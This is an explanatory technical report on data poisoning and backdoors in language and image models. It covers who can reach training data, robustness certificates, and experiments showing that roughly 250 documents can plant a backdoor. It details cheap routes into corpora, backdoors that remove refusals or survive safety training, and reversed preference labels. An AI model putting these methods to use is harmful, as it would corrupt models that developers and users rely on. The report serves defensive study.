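# Robustness of generative models to manipulated training and updating

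## Manipulated training: who can interfere, and what counts as withstanding it

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or code resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Both kinds learn their behavior from data rather than from hand-written rules. Developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure tunes them until the network fits a very large body of data.

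Most of a generative model's training data comes from people the developer doesn't know, and a few of them may want to change how the model turns out. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns, and a poisoned sample is a training example that an adversary has added or altered for that purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the practice to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that derived signatures for computer worms from network traffic. Generative models increase the scale of the problem, and their output is so open-ended that it takes some work to define what an unharmed model would look like.

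### From data to weights

Training needs a number for how badly the model is doing, the loss. A language model's loss on a passage x₁, x₂, … is usually

ℓ(θ; x) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights and p_θ for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token the model was sure of costs almost nothing; one to which it gave a probability of 1% costs about 4.6. The procedure then works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and takes a small step the other way. For a batch of B examples z₁ … z_B and a step size η:

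θ_new = θ_old − (η/B) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ_old; zᵢ).

Every example, honest or planted, contributes one term to that sum. A poisoned sample therefore moves the weights towards values that make it more predictable, and honest examples counteract this only to the extent that they involve the same kind of input. If the planted examples involve an odd phrase that occurs almost nowhere else, honest examples do very little to counteract them. Large networks also have spare capacity, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse at ordinary inputs.

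### Whose data enters at each stage

Developers repeat this step many times over several stages, and different people can reach the data at each stage. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a very large corpus, much of it gathered from the open web, so anyone who can publish a page can in principle contribute. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any team could read. They also note that some large collections are distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as files, so a person who buys one of the listed domains can choose what the next download retrieves from it.

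Post-training covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. It uses less data than pretraining, and people prepare that data more carefully. Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts paired with the desired responses, which may come from hired writers, public collections or other models. Preference training uses judgements of which responses are better, either directly or through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce responses the reward model scores highly. A dishonest judge can influence the assistant through the reward model without editing any of the assistant's text. Developers often recruit large numbers of judges, which makes it easier for an adversary to become one.

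A second company may then take the finished weights and fine-tune them on its own documents. That company is exposed to any manipulation in the data it collected and to any that the first developer failed to catch.

Some systems also keep learning after release. Online learning means repeatedly updating a deployed model with data or feedback that arrives during use, such as ratings, corrections and conversation logs, so any user may contribute to its training. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from outside generative AI. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on readings from the running plant, because the plant's normal behaviour changes over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to accept them, so that it later misses the real attack.

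### Changing the answer without changing the model

A model can give manipulated answers even if its training was not manipulated. In a prompt injection, an adversary places instructions in text that the model will read while it works, such as a web page or email. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, has a related weakness, since anyone who can edit the documents can change the answers. Vassilev and colleagues class both as attacks at inference time, when the model is answering rather than learning.

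An attack on the model's input leaves the weights unchanged, so once the altered document is removed, the next fresh query is unaffected. Removing a poisoned sample after training does not help by itself, because the sample has already affected the weights. But an input attack can also become a training attack. A page with planted instructions can mislead an assistant today and end up in a pretraining corpus next year, and a conversation corrupted by an injection becomes a poisoned sample as soon as somebody trains on the log.

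### What the adversary can change, knows and wants

The poisoning budget is how much the adversary may change, measured as a number of samples, a share of the data or a share of updates. Adversaries can add samples, alter existing ones or remove them. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all published work concerns insertion and substitution, so it is unclear how much an adversary could achieve by keeping honest material out of a corpus. Some adversaries control only half of an example. In a clean-label attack, they supply the input while someone else attaches the correct label. A dishonest judge in preference training controls the verdict but not the text.

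A stronger adversary controls the training procedure or the weights and passes on a finished model with the flaw built in. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and they complain, fairly, that researchers use "poisoning" both for this and for tampering with data. An adversary who tampers with data, unlike one who controls the training or weights, needs the victim's own training to introduce the flaw.

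An adversary's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the data, the architecture and the training settings, to black-box, where they can only send queries. Grey-box covers everything between. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an adversary who knows the training data and one who knows the architecture but not the weights. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a commercial model, but researchers assume it when they evaluate a defence, because a defence should still work if its details become known.

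An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse overall. One early attack on spam filters added spam full of words from legitimate mail to the training set, until the filter began discarding legitimate mail. This damage usually shows up in routine performance figures. A targeted falsehood is harder to catch because the model goes wrong on only one subject or a handful of questions and behaves normally elsewhere. The hardest to catch is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

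In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, but an adversary has replaced 50 of them with pairs in which the question mentions a cast-iron pan and the answer rhymes. The poisoning budget is 50 samples, or 0.5% of the data, and the trigger is the mention of cast iron. After training, a tester asks 200 new questions about cast-iron pans and gets rhymes in 188 cases. The attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the adversary wanted, is therefore 94%. Clean performance is how well the assistant does on everything else. If graders accept 91% of its ordinary answers, and also 91% of those from an assistant trained on untouched data, the usual quality checks will not reveal the attack. A careful tester would also need to measure how often the untouched assistant rhymes about cast iron,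 since only the difference between the two rates is due to the attack.

Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors in classifiers as the only attack in which the adversary must control both the training data and the later input, because someone has to insert the trigger. In this example, the prankster doesn't need to control the later input, because ordinary owners of cast-iron pans will set off the rhymes themselves. Fendley and colleagues allow for such cases, in which an attacker selects a topic or concept instead of inserting a fixed string and leaves the later inputs untouched. A backdoor in a language model can therefore reach people who have never had any contact with the adversary.

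### Robustness as a claim about every dataset

People often call a model robust when it has come through some tests. A stricter definition starts from the training set D and a budget r, and considers every dataset that differs from D in at most r items. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, write this collection as

B_r(D) = { D′ : |D △ D′| ≤ r },

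where △ picks out the items that are in one dataset and missing from the other. Let T be the training procedure and φ some property that the model should have, for example that its answer to a given question stays the same. Training is robust for φ at budget r if

φ(T(D′)) holds for every D′ in B_r(D).

Taken literally, the formula counts a replaced sample twice, once for the removal and once for the addition, so the prankster's 50 replacements need r = 100. How replacements are counted can therefore double or halve a reported budget. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so a full statement must either fix those choices or require φ to hold for every outcome.

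Such a claim can be established with a certificate, a proof that no manipulation within a given budget can change a given output in a given way. Testing every manipulation is infeasible, since there are more than 10⁵³ ways to delete just ten samples from a set of a million, and each would need its own training run. A certificate can be useful even when the data has already been manipulated. If the developer's dataset contains up to r planted additions, the dataset without them lies within distance r. A proof that an answer is the same for every dataset within that distance therefore shows that the clean data would have produced the same answer.

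A more familiar kind of result is that an attack lowered quality by 0.1% on average. An average over prompts is compatible with complete failure on one prompt in a thousand, and a backdoor is this kind of failure. Averaging over attacks has a similar problem. A thousand random contaminations may all be harmless, but adversaries search for a harmful one and may find it. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very powerful and soon fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

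The strict definition gives no guarantee at r + 1. It also holds trivially for a model that ignores its training data and gives everyone the same reply, so a robustness figure means little without clean performance alongside it.

### Resilience

Resilience is the ability to detect manipulation that has already taken effect, limit its harm, and restore a sound model. Robustness does not provide any of these abilities.

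A hospital trains a model once and has a proof that altering up to 20 training samples cannot change the model's answers to a list of important questions. The hospital keeps no record of where the samples came from and no earlier copy of the weights, and nobody checks the answers after launch. The model is robust to alterations within that limit, but if someone has altered 500 samples, the hospital has no way to find out and no earlier version to restore.

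Suppose a chat service updates every night on users' ratings, and thirty coordinated accounts can shift its behaviour in a single night. The service is not robust at any useful attack budget. But each morning the operators compare its answers to a fixed set of questions with the previous day's answers. If something looks wrong, they restore the previous day's weights, discard the suspicious ratings and repeat the update. This makes the service resilient to changes that the questions reveal, although it cannot undo harm done before the operators notice. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the questions would go undetected, and after enough nights the saved copies would contain it too.

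### Why generated text is harder to protect than a label

Much of the theory of poisoning comes from work on classifiers, which pick one label from a short list, so it can reasonably require that the label not change. But a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴⁷⁰) possible 100-token outputs, and many of them are good answers to the same question.

Ghitu and Wicker define two versions of the requirement. Stability means that no manipulation within the budget changes any token of the output. Validity means that no manipulation within the budget can make the model produce an output from a set defined beforehand as harmful. In their example of a laboratory instruction, 2.2 grams in place of 2.3 is a real error, and validity rules it out only if someone has listed it in advance. Stability can be stricter than necessary, however. In their example of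 advice on cleaning a kitchen, changing the first word from "You" to "To" violates stability, although the change is harmless and the danger lies in telling the reader to mix two products that together give off poisonous gas. Validity allows such harmless changes, but somebody has to write the list of harmful outputs, and a list of exact sentences will miss paraphrases.

The order of writing causes further trouble. A language model chooses each token in the light of those before it:

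p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A generative model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so an adversary who changes the second token also changes the input for every later token. A guarantee for the tenth token that takes the first nine as given therefore gives no protection on its own. For this reason, certificates designed for classifiers do not carry over directly to generated text, although Ghitu and Wicker have built some certificates for it.

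Attacks are also harder to measure in generative models than in classifiers. A classifier's error can be measured by comparing two labels, but measuring how often a poisoned generative model inserts an insult into its answers requires a test for insults. The measured attack success rate therefore depends partly on how good that test is. Clean performance is hard to measure for the same reason, and Fendley and colleagues recommend using several scores instead of a single accuracy figure.

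### The NIST taxonomy and Article 15

The definitions above are narrower than the official ones. In the March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness as the capacity to withstand security and privacy challenges in general, so the term also covers manipulated prompts and attempts to extract private data. They take their concepts of robustness and resilience from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and gauge both by risk, meaning how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. This approach has no r and no required property, and the taxonomy deliberately makes no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable. That is probably sensible for an organisation weighing its options, but it means two developers can both claim robustness in NIST's sense after withstanding very different amounts of poisoning.

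*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's page, legally requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what it is for. The article sets no numerical budget either, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. It discusses robustness mainly in connection with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests achieving it through backup or fail-safe plans, which this report's definitions would class as resilience. It places data poisoning under cybersecurity, where providers must take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and pretrained components. Under this report's definitions, prevention corresponds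 to robustness and most of the other measures to resilience.

A separate clause requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs alter the distribution of the data that returns to it, and places it under non-adversarial robustness, since it needs no attacker. Deliberate manipulation by users would more naturally fall under the separate requirement of resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. But the wording does not settle whether this term covers a registered user who submits dishonest ratings through the ordinary feedback button, since that user appears to be authorised to use it.

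## How much poisoned data is needed

For a large corpus, it matters greatly whether an adversary needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the data. Either way, the adversary first has to get material into the corpus. Research on poisoning mostly assumed that the adversary could do this, until *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) worked out what it would cost.

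### How outsiders' data reaches a corpus

Many image collections circulate as lists of web addresses, because the files take up too much space or raise copyright and privacy problems, so anyone who buys an expired domain on a list can change the images that later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. When they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in a private copy of LAION-400M, a model trained on it to match images to text misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

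Their other method used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but training sets draw on periodic snapshots of the whole site, and a bad edit that is live when its article is copied stays in the snapshot. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when a given article would be copied.

Defending against either route takes fairly little effort. A curator can publish a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that stops matching if someone swaps the file. Whoever takes a snapshot can visit pages in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have seen them. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the hash check, but three large collections released later had no hashes. A hash also doesn't protect against a page that was already malicious when the curator first collected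 it. Carlini and colleagues found no sign of a real expired-domain attack.

Since then, researchers have found a way in that needs neither an expired domain nor a list of what the developer will collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied ordinary comment sections. Most comments never reach a model, so they estimated the chance of inclusion as a product:

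P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) ≈ 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

Researchers looked for comments on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora, and found them on 3.4% of the pages. To estimate how often comments would survive processing, they replaced real comments in saved copies of the pages with invented question-and-answer pairs, then ran the copies through the tools that produced Dolma 3, an open corpus. Advertisements did not survive the same test because the archive saves pages before the ads load.

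An inclusion rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents, which is 0.067%. At that rate, an adversary would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones included. This estimate could be too low or too high. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they couldn't see how many comments spam protection would have blocked, and other developers filter data differently. But most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, and an adversary could skip such pages.

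### The case for a share

The figure of 250 poisoned samples comes from an experiment that overturned the assumption in earlier work that an adversary needs a fixed share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted several backdoors during pretraining, including one that made the model answer with gibberish and one that made it repeat the user's prompt. Their adversary controlled 0.1% of the data, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

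It is natural to measure poisoned data as a share of the training set. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, poisoned examples supply about a thousandth of the terms in each training step, and doubling the clean data halves that share. Developers also train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it, is about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would be trained on 260 billion tokens. An adversary who needed to poison 0.1% of those would have to plant 260 million tokens, and that number would grow with the size of the model.

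Poisoning 0.1% of the training data was possible in theory. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that badly timed snapshots could let an adversary alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so altering Wikipedia alone would probably no longer be enough to reach 0.1%.

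Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. The number of poisoned samples and their share of the dataset therefore rose and fell together, so their experiments could not show which of the two mattered.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their proportion by holding the number fixed while the dataset grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each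 of the 24 settings three times with different random choices, producing 72 models.

The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document consisted of an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as hard to predict as a series of fair draws from 50 tokens. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than sensible prose. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because text with such a rise was visibly broken.

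With 250 documents the attack succeeded at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's data and 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-weight model at its standard dataset size. The share fell by a factor of more than twenty and the result stayed the same. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the largest model would have needed some 155,000 documents of that length.

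Only three counts of poisoned documents were tested, so the successes and failures alone don't rule out some rise in the number needed as models grow. If the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240, the table of results would look the same. The training curves further limit how large that rise could be. At any given point in training, models assigned the same total number of poisoned documents had read equally many of them but very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor still took hold at similar points, most clearly in the runs with 500 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean data.

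The result can only be extrapolated to larger corpora. If 420,000 tokens were still enough in a corpus of 11 trillion, they would make up about 0.000004% of it, but nobody has published such a run. The figure of 250 documents also can't simply be combined with Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, as they do to estimate the cost of an attack, because their comments averaged only 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of Souly and colleagues' documents. They also tested whether fluent questions and answers survived, whereas the 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish. When Graf and colleagues simulated a developer who has another model rewrite web text before training, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

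### Batches, timing and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested whether anything besides the number of poisoned samples mattered. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published intermediate copies, and resumed training from the halfway point with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Depending on the run, every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch contained poisoned samples, which made up 10%, 25% or 50% of that batch. After the same number of poisoned samples, attack success rates were similar across runs, regardless of how much clean data came between those samples.

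The model needed somewhat more poisoned samples when they were packed more densely into fewer batches. Souly and colleagues guess that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, and a batch produces only one update however many poisoned samples it holds. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 samples, so each update uses 512 poisoned samples at 50% density but only about 100 at 10%. An adversary whose documents are scattered thinly through a huge corpus wastes almost none this way.

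Training a model on more clean text first may not increase the amount of poisoned data an attack needs. Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on fully poisoned batches, using the same step size. All three copies had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches.

The count also dominated in supervised fine-tuning. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and the number of poisoned samples needed hardly moved. They fitted a formula to the results, with β for the number of poisoned samples and n for the size of the dataset:

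attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

Solving the formula for an attack success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the raw results also show that the number of poisoned samples needed depends only weakly on n. When they planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples.

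A developer's training settings can change the number of poisoned samples needed more than a hundredfold increase in clean data does. On GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the step size by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90.

These behaviours (producing gibberish, changing language and dropping a refusal) are all easy to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour would need more poisoned samples, or whether its success would depend on the number of samples at all. They also did not test their pretrained backdoors against the full post-training used to turn a model into a product.

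### A higher threshold, and an attack that follows the share

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning in agents, which act by calling tools such as a command line, with 161 fine-tuning runs on one small model. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, again decided whether a hidden extra tool call took hold. None did below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The share still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also made the extra call without the trigger.

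A complicated behaviour may well need more examples than a simple one, but the agent experiments do not isolate this effect. They also used a different model and different training settings, and changing the settings alone shifted Souly and colleagues' threshold more than fourfold.

A covert attack on fine-tuning contradicts the count rule more directly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short, harmless-looking answers written by another model that had been told to favour a particular subject. The trained model picked up the preference even though their filters had removed every detectable mention of the subject. Doubling the poisoned samples from 2,000 to 4,000, while keeping them at 40% of the dataset, did not make the attack more effective. They tested only one model with one favoured subject and varied the dataset size only by a factor of two,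 a much narrower basis than Souly and colleagues had. The experiment also had no trigger, which is an important difference from Souly and colleagues' work.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen an attack, whereas both rules assume that it weakens the attack or has no effect. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a particular user name. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users, the new copy answered 72% of questions in German if the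 prompt contained the original user name, and none if it didn't.

Extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for just as many steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German. In a fixed set of 30,000 lists, the attack success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

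The numbers experiment relies on an odd effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. This usually requires both models to start from the same weights, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. When they poisoned Qwen3-8B with 600 archaic bird names, it adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, they put a white patch on 500 digits and labelled them all 7. The classifier then labelled other kinds of patched digit as 7 only 9.8% of the time, but 60.5% once they had added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. Adding 9,000 more examples of the digits they had never poisoned lowered the rate to 6.2%.

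The clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. A result on harmful behaviour was weaker. Training on a mix of answers that exploited their grading criterion and clean answers to similar tasks raised the rate of misaligned replies under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%. Both figures are the highest rates reached during each run, not the final rates.

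Their explanation is a regression small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the strength of the trait is the sum of two learned weights, u for the task (continuing a list) and v for the trigger. Each of n_p poisoned examples contains both features and carries the trait, which pushes u + v towards 1. Each of n_c clean examples contains only the task and lacks the trait, which pushes u towards 0. A penalty keeps both weights small, and it bears harder on v, because a name is only a small part of the input. In the simplest case, training minimises

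n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c·u² + a·u² + c·v²,

with a much smaller than c. An ordinary question that contains the trigger but no list of numbers then brings out the trait with strength

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task (it is 1 in the simplest case).

With poison alone, the easiest way to fit the data is to attribute the trait to the task, so u grows and v stays near zero. Adding matching clean examples rules out that solution and leaves only the trigger to explain the trait. Clarke and colleagues use the illustrative constants a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, v is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean ones are added. However much clean data is added, v cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), where n_p is the number of poisoned examples. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000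 poisoned examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.06 for 100, which is consistent with their finding that Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the trait at all. They chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not evidence that the formula predicts exact values.

The regression leaves some results unexplained. Contrary to the formula, Gemma-3-4b-it, another open model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. When poisoned examples were so rare that a typical batch held fewer than one, extra clean data weakened the effect again. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested pretraining or large models, so for now the effect is a reason to be careful with fine-tuning data.

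### False content without a trigger

Many adversaries have no use for a trigger. Someone spreading a medical falsehood, for example, wants the model to repeat it to every patient. Without a trigger, developers have no odd phrase to search for. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. But 0.001% is 100,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 billion and 100 million in a corpus of 10 trillion, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many tokens an adversary would need at another scale.

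Graf and colleagues' training runs come closer to an answer. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight, and mixed in text that always favoured one company over a rival. The poison drew on 40 written examples for each pair of companies. They then measured how often the model found a statement favouring the chosen company likelier than the same statement with the names swapped. They report their budgets as shares, but the number of poisoned tokens is easy to work out:

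| Model size (weights) | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens, approx. | Shift towards the favoured company (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Models with similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, even though the shares differed tenfold. At an equal share of 0.001%, the smaller model shifted by 3.0 points and the larger by 11.1. The agreement isn't perfect, since a model with 150 million weights and about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-weight model with about 520,000 shifted by only 11.2. Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to separate count from share, and they measured these shifts before post-training, which considerably reduced them in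 the larger models. Even so, the shift seems to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share, and the poisoning used no trigger.

### Which rule goes with which behaviour

One possible reconciliation follows from Clarke and colleagues' regression, although it is an inference from a toy model and none of these experiments tested it directly. Where there is a trigger and plenty of ordinary data without it, the strength of the backdoor approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and on nothing else. Take the trigger away, and only the weight on the task remains:

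u = n_p / (n_p + n_c + a).

In a large dataset, whether a trait with no cue of its own takes hold depends on the poisoned share, because the trait has to compete with every clean example of the same kind. The covert preference in Draganov and colleagues' experiment was such a trait. Clarke and colleagues cite a consistent earlier finding from subliminal learning, where replacing a quarter of the data with samples from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the trait.

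On this reading, the amount of poison needed depends on how much honest data contains the same cue. Almost no honest data contains a made-up trigger. Comparisons between two particular companies may be rare enough to behave in much the same way, which would explain why Graf and colleagues' results depend on the number of poisoned examples. A falsehood about a common vaccine would compete with a large amount of accurate text, so the adversary should need more poison as the corpus grows. A falsehood about an obscure drug might need only a fixed number of pages. Nobody has yet tested this by planting false claims on subjects with different amounts of honest coverage and varying the size of the corpus.

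The evidence that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, is strongest for simple backdoors with a rare trigger, both in pretraining of models with up to 13 billion weights and in supervised fine-tuning. The same probably holds for hidden tool calls, though more examples are needed and the evidence comes from one small model. For covert traits without a trigger, the limited evidence so far suggests that the share is the better predictor. Which measure matters more in preference training is still unknown. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request, but Souly and colleagues note that such studies didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the 5% could reflect either a minimum share or a minimum number.

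## Whether later training removes or strengthens planted behaviour

Most of the thresholds in the previous section come from models that researchers tested as soon as the poisoned training ended. Commercial models go through further training after that, and clean data in those later stages removes planted behaviour in some cases but not others. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model write insecure code remained active after safety training with reinforcement learning. In experiments from 2026, clean preference training reduced one backdoor's success rate to almost zero, while another backdoor, planted in pretraining, was nearly unchanged after a whole clean post-training pipeline.

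### What one reversed preference does

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the desired response. Poisoned samples therefore change the weights in the same way.

Preference training uses a prompt x with two responses, y⁺, which the judge preferred, and y⁻, which the judge rejected. A reward model gives each response a score r, and its loss on one pair is

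ℓ_RM = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. The reinforcement learning that follows, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), subtracts from the assistant's score a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves:

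ℓ_DPO = − log σ(m), with m = β · [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ].

Here p_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage, and β is a constant, typically 0.1 or 0.2 in the experiments below. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the other.

Take a prompt that asks for help with a fraud, where y⁺ refuses and y⁻ complies. Write g for ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x), the direction in which refusing becomes likelier relative to complying. An honest judge and a judge who reverses the label produce these gradients:

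honest: ∇ℓ = − β · σ(−m) · g

reversed: ∇ℓ = + β · σ(m) · g

Training steps go against the gradient, so the honest pair moves the weights along g and the reversed pair moves them in the opposite direction. At the start, m is 0 and both factors equal 0.5, so the two pairs cancel out. Once the model has learned to refuse this request and m is 3, another honest copy of the pair has a factor of about 0.05, while a reversed copy has a factor of about 0.95. The reversed copy's gradient is then about twenty times as large, because the loss puts most weight on pairs that the model ranks opposite to their label.

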